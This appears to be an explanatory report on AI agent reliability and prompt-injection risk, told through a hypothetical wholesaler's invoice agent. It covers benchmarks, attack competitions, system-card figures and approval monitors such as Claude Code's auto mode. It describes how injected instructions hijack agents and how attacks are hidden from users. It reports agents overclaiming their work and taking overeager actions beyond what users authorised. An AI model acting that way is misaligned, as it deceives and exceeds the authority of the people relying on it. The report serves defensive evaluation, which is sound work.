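When the researchers gave four OpenAI models tools for running code and handling files, the final scores fell by six points on average. GPT-5.4 lost about three. The right tool lets an agent change one line without retyping the whole file, but the models often rewrote the files by hand. They also had to process two to five times as much text. The researchers used a basic agent program, and a better one might have produced different results.

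Microsoft's later *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* cautions against reading too much into the results. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that doesn't measure whether an agent completed a task or satisfied its user. Commercial systems can also reduce the damage with checking loops and specialised tools.

Microsoft sells such systems, but the point is fair. The wholesaler's agent would normally add an entry through the accounting software, which does not change the other entries. The test is more relevant to documents that an agent rewrites in full, such as a price list or a contract.

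Models have also improved quickly on this test. GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. But a ledger with that score would have lost more than a quarter of its content, which would still make it useless.

### Right on average, or right every time

An agent's average score doesn't show whether it can repeat a success. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied this separately from accuracy. The researchers, from Princeton University, took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

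- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it still works when a tool fails or someone rewords the request.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks the rules, and how serious the consequences are.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, involves web research and work with files. In the second, tau-bench, the agent handles customer service for a simulated airline. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up records, and changes bookings or issues refunds under the airline's rules. The researchers used only 26 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found mistakes in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times.

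Tau-bench measures repeated success with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate runs. Pass^k falls as k increases, whereas the similarly named pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k runs, rises.

Suppose two agents each process 90% of the wholesaler's invoices correctly. The first has a 90% chance of success on every invoice. The second always succeeds on 90% of the invoices and always fails on the rest, perhaps because it can't read electricity bills. The first agent's pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the second's is 90%.

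Rabanser and colleagues measure the same difference with a score for outcome consistency. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and then average over all tasks. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. If the first agent succeeds in exactly 90% of runs on every task, it scores 0.64, while the second agent scores 1.

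If each agent processes 600 different invoices once, both will get about 60 wrong. But the second agent's mistakes are all on electricity bills, so the wholesaler can send those to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest. The first agent's mistakes could be anywhere, so the clerk would have to check every invoice. Consistency is valuable only alongside accuracy, because an agent that failed every task every time would also score 1 for consistency.

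The newer models improved on some of these measures. They were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates. They also broke the rules of tau-bench less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Outcome consistency barely improved. The models generally got better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on tau-bench, but they made no clear progress on GAIA, and some of the newest models got worse. Even a perfectly calibrated agent can lack this ability. For example, if an agent reports 90% confidence on every invoice and gets 90% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk choose which invoices to check.

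The Princeton researchers conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Their results were better on tau-bench, which resembles office work more closely than GAIA does, but 26 tasks are a small sample. They also tested only one agent program on each set of tasks and used a language model to identify broken rules.

In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of an earlier version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they could be wrong because inconsistency might stop mattering if agents became accurate enough. They think high-stakes unsupervised work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. The wholesaler would have one wrong invoice about every seven weeks at 99.9%, and about every 14 years at 99.999%. A business could tolerate far more errors in small, capped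 refunds.

The researchers also admit that slow progress may still be fast enough. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Longer tasks and higher success rates

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks progress by an agent's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

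METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days, but it was four to six times shorter.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model METR had tested and the first to run Anthropic's office shop. Its horizon was 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord calculates that if that ratio holds for other models, agents will reach 80% success on a task about 14 months after they reach 50%.

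The ratio is approximate. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's March 2026 figures of about 55 and 20 minutes for the same model. Newer models can do much longer tasks, so the gap between the two horizons is now more informative than their lengths.

The wholesaler's problem is reliability rather than task length. A clerk needs five minutes for an invoice, which is well within even Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon. But an agent that got 80% of the invoices right would still get 120 a month wrong. The company needs to know how long a task an agent can complete at least 99% of the time, and METR says it has too few test tasks to measure even the 95% horizon with confidence.

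The missing figure depends on how the risk of failure changes during a task. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute, its success rate would have a half-life, and a half-life of 59 minutes would imply a 99% horizon of about 51 seconds. But in February 2026 Ord argued that the risk falls as a task goes on, which would change the answer.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs of the same task can show how the risk changes during the task, but horizon curves can't. In an October 2026 preprint cited there, Pranay Mahendrakar finds that how the risk changes barely affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every forecast of high reliability. The wholesaler therefore can't use the fast growth of METR's headline figure to predict when an agent will get 99.9% of its invoices right.

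Doublings of the horizon don't always represent equal progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

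All of these are software tasks. When METR reviewed a sample of failed attempts, it found that agents still struggled in "messier" settings, where they get no clear feedback or have to look for relevant information. Both problems are common in an accounts department. For example, an agent that pays the wrong electricity bill may not find out until the supplier sends a reminder.

### What the models of late 2026 can do

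Optimists can also reply that the models in these studies are out of date. The published DELEGATE-52 and Princeton results don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "the world's best computer use model" and says it can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran the newer models repeatedly on 507 simulated office tasks. The tasks covered retail, hotel and travel bookings, car insurance and two companies' internal help desks. A typical task was to refund part of an order after checking that the customer was eligible. When the agent finished, software checked the company's records and passed the agent only if it had made every required change and no others.

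*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the work of junior auditors. The agents had to complete 45 workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record how they checked a company's accounts. They received an average of 179 files for each audit. A workpaper passed only if it met all of the roughly ten grading criteria.

| Work | Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks completed on every attempt |
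|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Business tasks, 20 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Audit workpapers, 8 attempts | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Audit workpapers, 8 attempts | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| Audit workpapers, 8 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |

Errors haven't disappeared. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts still have to review the agents' audit work. Their grading was strict, since one wrong figure could fail a whole workpaper, but a workpaper that passed could still contain errors outside the sample they checked.

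The business results are more encouraging than they look, because many of Claude Opus 5's failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks, as with the agent that couldn't read electricity bills. If the model had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only about 0.03% of them, but it did so on 47.5%. A company could give the tasks it tends to fail to a person, if it could identify them.

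Newer models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 5 more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's single-attempt score of 32.1%, but GPT-5.4 scored 65.4%, higher than the newer GPT-6 Astra. A model could also do well on one kind of work and poorly on another. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 68.6% of the retail tasks but 8.3% of the insurance tasks.

The model that can solve the most tasks isn't always the most consistent. In the programming test *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks on all five attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved nine. A programmer who can test several versions and keep the best might therefore prefer Claude, but a company that has to get a payment right the first time would have more reason to choose GPT-6 Astra.

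On simpler jobs, the best models are already quite consistent. Wan and colleagues found that requiring success on all five attempts lowered the leading models' scores by only two to four percentage points, while one small model lost 26 points. This suggests that consistency can improve with capability, at least where instructions are clear and the agent can find everything it needs. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests longer analytical work, GPT-6 Astra was also fairly consistent but much less successful. In one group of 48 tasks, it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 42% of the tasks and all three times on 35%.

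### Whether checking can catch the remaining errors

Companies can reduce errors without waiting for a perfect model by adding a checking loop, in which software or a second model examines each result and sends bad ones back. If the agent gets 99% of steps right and the loop corrects 90% of its errors, the effective error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37% to about 90%.

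The checker needs reliable information of its own to do this. The wholesaler's electricity bills have no purchase orders, so the checker could compare them only with earlier bills. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that a model that simply reconsiders its answers can spoil correct ones. A company testing a loop should therefore count the correct answers the loop spoils as well as the errors it fixes. A second copy of the same model may also share the first one's blind spots, as Claudius's manager did.

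Some of the remaining failures should be fairly easy for software to detect. Li and colleagues found that more than 96% of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra's failures on the business tasks involved trouble with tools. The agents didn't recover from an error message or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. Software outside the model could refer any task with an unresolved tool error to a clerk. It would miss the 2% or so of failures in which the agent made the wrong change without a tool error, and it would probably also refer some tasks the agent had done correctly.

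The agent's own report is a poor substitute for such a check. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes 1,200 runs in which six models had to review collections of documents, either alone or with the help of other agents. They read more of the material with help, but when they hadn't read all of it, they still gave misleading accounts of how much they had reviewed.

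The wholesaler would learn more from testing an agent on its own invoices than from any of these benchmarks. It could have the agent process each of last month's 600 invoices several times in a shadow copy of its accounts, like the one Petersson of Andon Labs suggests, and assign a clerk the kinds of invoice that the agent sometimes got wrong. Even if the agent then processed 600 new invoices without a mistake, its true error rate on ordinary invoices could plausibly be as high as 0.5%, or three errors a month.

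## How often injected instructions succeed

The wholesaler would learn very little about prompt injection by testing an agent on last month's invoices, because probably none of them contained planted instructions. Measuring that risk requires attacking the agent on purpose. Researchers and AI companies now do this regularly and report attack success rates from 0% to more than 95%. The range is wide partly because they use different attacks and count different things.

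### How researchers test resistance

The simplest method is a fixed test set, in which researchers run the same stored attacks against every model. AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks used to test CaMeL, works this way. The agent receives an ordinary task and reads something containing an injected instruction. Software then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

Fixed sets of attacks take few resources to run, and they show whether a new model handles the same attacks better than an old one. But a model may resist these attacks only because its developer trained it on similar ones. Fixed sets also go out of date. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models had more or less mastered them.

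In an adaptive attack, a person or another AI model sees how the agent responds and revises the injected text until it works or the budget runs out. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do in practice, but the result depends heavily on the attacker's skill and budget.

Open competitions offer prizes to anyone who can make an agent misbehave. They produce a greater variety of attacks than one research team is likely to think of. But participants choose which models and tasks to attack, so some get more attention than others.

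### What a success rate counts

Suppose researchers test an agent in ten scenarios, such as paying an invoice or answering a complaint, and attack it 100 times in each. The attacks succeed 50 times in total, all in the same two scenarios. The success rate is 5% per attempt, but attacks succeed at least once in 20% of scenarios. A company whose work resembled those two scenarios would face a success rate of 25% per attempt, which neither figure shows.

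A third figure is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Attempts are rarely independent, though. An average success rate of 1% could also come from an agent that always follows the injected instruction in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others. Repeating the attack in the same scenario would then not change the result.

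The security company Gray Swan found that a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Ten attempts raised the rate to 33.6%, and 100 raised it to 63%, about 13 times the single-attempt rate. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% and 99%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

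The attacker doesn't have to make all those attempts on the victim. Someone who wanted to rob the wholesaler could subscribe to the same accounts software, practise on it for a week and then send the wholesaler a single invoice. The failed attempts that David C hopes will give attackers away would then be in the attacker's own logs. The wholesaler would have some protection if its set-up differed enough from the one the attacker practised on.

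### Near-zero scores that didn't last

Developers have often tested their defences only on fixed sets of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how misleading such tests can be in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden material from a model. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

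Nasr and colleagues chose an attack suited to each of 12 defences and kept revising it based on the results. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

Two of the defences change the prompt to help the model stay on task. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside content. AgentDojo's stored attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The team also held an online competition with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

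The researchers tested whether anyone could break each defence, regardless of the resources required, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their results therefore don't mean that an attacker would succeed against a current commercial agent 90% of the time. They also caution that their figures for different defences aren't necessarily comparable.

But the study shows that a low attack success rate on a fixed test doesn't prove an agent is secure. If a supplier tells the wholesaler that its agent blocks 99% of known attacks, the wholesaler should ask who tested it and whether those testers could try again after seeing it refuse.

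### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan ran the largest public test of indirect injection covered in detail so far, working with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

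In each scenario, an agent was partway through a harmless job and about to read something the participant had written. In one, the participant had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

Participants made 271,588 injection attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. Attempts succeeded against every model, least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

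The success rates are higher when counted by scenario. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The rate also depends on which attempts are counted, because participants could try an attack privately before asking the judges to score it. They submitted only 67,634 of their attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

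The requirement to hide the attack lowers the rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the conditions in only about half of those cases. For payments, the 16% figure is more relevant, because if an agent pays a thief, the wholesaler loses the money whether or not the agent mentions it. If the agent does report the payment, the wholesaler at least has a chance to call the bank.

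Success also varied by setting:

| What the agent was doing | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Using tools, for example in online retail, finance or health care | 4.82% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 3.13% |
| Programming | 2.51% |

The wholesaler's agent belongs in the first row. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the programming scenarios may have been harder to attack because they resembled the models' safety training. As with accidental errors, a good record in programming is weak evidence of how an agent would perform in an accounts department.

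More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. Across 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between test scores and how often attacks succeeded, and it could have been due to chance. A company's training methods seemed to matter more than a model's capability.

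### Attacks that work on several models

The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, an Alibaba model. These rates are higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once.

Attacks that worked on a strong model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. A criminal therefore has good reason to develop attacks against the most resistant model, because an attack that succeeds there will probably work on the others.

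A group of 63 nearly identical texts from one participant worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This supports the earlier worry that a message that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool many others. An attacker who found such a text could send it to thousands of companies without knowing which model each one used.

The participants did not seem to run out of ideas, since successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. If the models had only a few weaknesses, new successes should have become rarer as participants used them up. However, participants could also score by reusing an attack that had already worked, which may have kept the rate steady.

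Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get one chance to influence the agent. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. The carton forger would know much less about the wholesaler, but could send a second email that built on the agent's reply to the first, which the competition didn't allow.

The models also date from 2025, and most ran without their extended reasoning, which may have made them easier to manipulate. The paper's contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the study is more independent than a company's own report but not fully independent.

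### What the companies report about newer models

AI companies publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with most major releases. The cards from 2026 show large improvements. Each row below compares two models on the same test, but figures in different rows aren't comparable.

| Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated indirect attacks: average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
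| Gray Swan's attacks, in OpenAI's card: at least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards: 8.5% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, in Anthropic's card: success on one attempt | Claude Opus 4.8: 0.5% | Claude Opus 5: 0.2% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, in Anthropic's card: at least one success in 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |

The OpenAI figures come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the Anthropic figures come from the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

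Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% may not be comparable, even though Gray Swan supplied both tests, because the two companies report different results for the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts is 27.0% in OpenAI's card and 20.0% in Anthropic's. The companies may have used different attacks or model settings.

Even the ranking of models can change from one test to another. OpenAI also sells two less capable versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna. In OpenAI's automated test, they were slightly more resistant than Sol, with attack success rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. But in the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published, the other versions of GPT-5.6 were less resistant than Sol.

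OpenAI's 0.21% figure needs particular caution. OpenAI trained Astra to resist GPT-Red, an AI model that generates attacks, and then used attacks from GPT-Red in its internal test. The success rate fell by a factor of 18 on that test, but by a factor of about three on Gray Swan's. The two tests count success differently, which may explain part of the gap. Another possible explanation is that Astra learned to recognise GPT-Red's style better than it learned to resist injection in general.

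Gray Swan's test has a weakness too. OpenAI ran 1,810 stored attacks from competitions held in the first months of 2026, well before Astra's release in September, so the participants couldn't revise their attacks after seeing how Astra responded. Given the work by Nasr and colleagues, a good result on stored attacks is encouraging, but it can't show how well Astra would resist people targeting it specifically.

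OpenAI also tested whether its models would obey strangers' instructions on a simulated message board. The agents were given a browsing task that didn't require the board, where posts asked them to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these requests in 52% of runs. Astra never did, though it engaged with the board in 27% of runs.

For Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's claim in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model is "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection" therefore does not mean that it improved on every kind of misuse.

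Paying invoices is repetitive work, so cheaper models may matter more to the wholesaler than flagship models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive jobs, follows hidden commands much less often than its predecessor.

### The setting and the safeguards

How well a model resists injected instructions can depend heavily on the setting. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to manipulate Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted programming environment failed, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%, which would still be far too high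 for an agent with access to a bank account.

Safeguards helped much more in the browser tests that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of all attacks that succeeded, not the chance of at least one success.

| Model | No added safeguards | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
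| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

In this test, the improved safeguards around the model helped more than a better model did, since Claude Sonnet 4 with them resisted more attacks than Claude Opus 4.5 without them. A company that builds its own agent on Anthropic's models can't assume it will get the protection Anthropic measured in its own browser product.

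By the summer of 2026, no attack on Claude Opus 5 had succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result applies to Anthropic's own software.

That is a large improvement, but a test of 129 scenarios can't show that the success rate is zero. If attacks worked in 2.3% of all similar scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time, and real attackers wouldn't choose scenarios at random.

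Companies also differ in how much they disclose, according to VentureBeat's comparison of what they had published by mid-2026. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings and shown how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score in one setting for GPT-5.5, though it published more for Astra. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.x. A company that reports a 78.6% attack success rate after 200 attempts may look less secure than one that never ran the test, so buyers should be careful not to penalise disclosure.

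### Attacks outside the laboratory

Google looked for injected instructions on the public web by searching Common Crawl, an archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. The researchers first searched for phrases typical of known attacks, then used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious passage seemed out of place, and then checked the results themselves.

Many of the passages they found were harmless, such as examples in articles about prompt injection. Others were pranks, requests to AI agents to leave the site alone, or attempts to shape how an AI assistant would summarise the page. A small number aimed to steal data, and some would have deleted a user's files if an agent had obeyed them. Google thought those unlikely to work. Most of the people who wrote the passages seemed to be experimenting, and few used the advanced techniques that researchers had already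 published.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. If that pace continued, it would roughly triple in a year. But Google doesn't say how many malicious pages it started with, so the increase may be small in absolute terms. Google also counted only attempts, so its study doesn't measure how many agents obeyed.

Its search would miss any attack with unfamiliar wording. It didn't cover most social media, and it couldn't cover email or invoices, which are the wholesaler's main exposure. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of injections on live websites in the same week.

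Hidden text that promotes a product is the least dramatic kind of injection, but it may be the first to affect businesses. Google found websites with hidden instructions for AI assistants to recommend their products over competitors'. If the wholesaler asked its agent to find a cheaper carton supplier, such a page could influence the choice. The wholesaler would still receive real cartons, but at a slightly higher price, and would probably never learn why.

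The best-known successful attacks on commercial products are demonstrations by researchers. They include the email that manipulated ChatGPT in half of OpenAI's tests, the web form that tricked Salesforce's agents, and EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw and said it had affected no customers.

These cases show that injection worked against products companies were already using, but not that criminals have made money from it. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters got free goods from their vending machine, but Anthropic had invited them to test it, and they relied more on forged documents than on hidden instructions.

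A lack of publicly confirmed thefts would be only weak evidence of safety. The competition rewarded attacks that left no sign in the agent's reply, and participants produced thousands of them. A company robbed this way might blame an ordinary error or an employee, or it might find the cause and not disclose it.

Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their own work. Google sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in this forecast, but the reasoning is sensible, since attackers have more to gain from an agent that can pay invoices than from one that can only read them.

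### Whether better models can solve the problem

David C doubts that anyone can solve prompt injection inside the model. He calls an agent a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he thinks a language model is "inherently confusable".

He therefore advises companies to assume that some risk will remain, and to avoid using a language model for any job where they can't accept that risk. He suggests designing the system as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. He also warns companies about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

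Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

The reason for optimism is that injected instructions now succeed less often. David C wrote his article in December 2025, before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra existed. Training has since made models clearly harder to manipulate, even though they still read instructions and data as one stream of text. People also have no separate channel for instructions, yet most clerks don't obey every sentence they read. A model might similarly learn to judge whose instructions to follow, without the strict separation of instructions and data that databases have.

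The falling rates are still consistent with David C's main claim that the risk may never reach zero, and he recommends several ways of making attacks less likely. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the rate can fall so low that a company no longer needs protection outside the model.

The success rate a business can tolerate depends on how much a thief could gain. Suppose the wholesaler's agent could pay a forger up to the daily cap of £60,000, and each attempt worked 0.2% of the time, as in Anthropic's test of Opus 5. If the attempts were independent, 100 emails would give the forger an 18% chance of success, worth almost £11,000 on average. If each attempt cost £1, attacking the wholesaler would remain profitable until the success rate fell below one in 60,000.

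Existing tests are too small to demonstrate a rate that low. Researchers would need about 180,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident of it, and the 2026 competition had about 21,000 per model. Even 180,000 failed attacks would be evidence only about the kinds of attack that people had tried, and a new kind could quickly change the result.

The optimists would have convincing evidence if skilled attackers in a competition knew how the defence worked, had months and a large budget, and still failed in every setting. Successful attacks would have to stop as attempts continued, instead of rising steadily as they did in 2026. Other researchers would also have to repeat the result with new attacks. A mathematical guarantee would be stronger evidence, but so far researchers have got one only from software around the model, such as CaMeL.

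David C's position would gain support if new attacks kept beating models that old attacks had almost never beaten, as happened to the 12 defences. Gray Swan hopes to hold a new competition every quarter with the latest models, so there may soon be evidence either way.

The wholesaler can act without waiting for the answer. If built-in limits capped what a forger could take at £500, an attempt that costs £1 and has a 0.2% chance of success would at best break even on average.

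## Whether human reviewers catch what matters

A company that keeps a human reviewer expects that person to stop whatever gets past the model and the built-in limits. If three of the wholesaler's 600 monthly invoices are wrong, a clerk who reviews them all will see about 200 good invoices for every bad one. She has to spot the bad one from what the screen shows, in the time she has, and a forged invoice is designed to look like the rest.

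Reviewers may tire and stop reading the agent's requests, which researchers call approval fatigue. Even alert reviewers who read the requests may defer to the agent, which is automation bias. And no reviewer can find an error if the screen doesn't show the information needed to detect it. Sending reviewers fewer requests might eliminate the fatigue, but it wouldn't add the missing information.

### What a high approval rate shows

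The largest study of approvals comes from programming. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of all commands, and so would a user who rejected 3% at random without reading any. To tell these users apart, we would need to know how many of the commands they approved were dangerous.

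Other figures suggest many users would rather not be asked. 62% of users had at some point either switched the requests off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, so they are willing to say no. But a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a single command, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either.

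Anthropic measured carelessness directly by having a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers were not told which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

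Approval fatigue would explain the fall during the session but not the low starting point, since five in six testers approved the command before they had much time to get tired.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so a programmer protecting her company's database might read more carefully. Anthropic was also comparing people with a product it wanted to make the default. But people who caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did would still have approved most of them.

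### Anthropic's automatic approver

That product is auto mode, in which a second model takes over the approvals. Anthropic released it as a preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and began making it the default for individual and team subscribers in August.

Reading files and editing code inside the user's own project need no check. For riskier actions, a fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it objects, the model considers the action again and reasons at greater length before it decides. Anthropic reports error rates for the filter alone and for the whole process:

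| Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent takes an overeager action when it tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised, as when the assistant removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

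The second stage makes the approver miss more dangerous actions, but it greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are overeager. The fast filter alone would catch about nine of them and stop about 850 harmless actions, so about one alarm in 90 would be real. With both stages, the approver would catch about eight and stop 40 harmless actions, so one alarm in six would be real. A person who had to investigate 90 alarms to find one real problem would probably soon stop.

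The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for hijacked agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) counts the alerts a detector would send an analyst per 1,000 sessions. The detectors it studies read the record of a finished session, so they could alert the wholesaler to the carton forger only after the agent had made the change.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the 1,053 testers did. It stopped 800 that a tester approved and allowed only six that a tester stopped. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then tested it with synthetic attacks. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened the approver.

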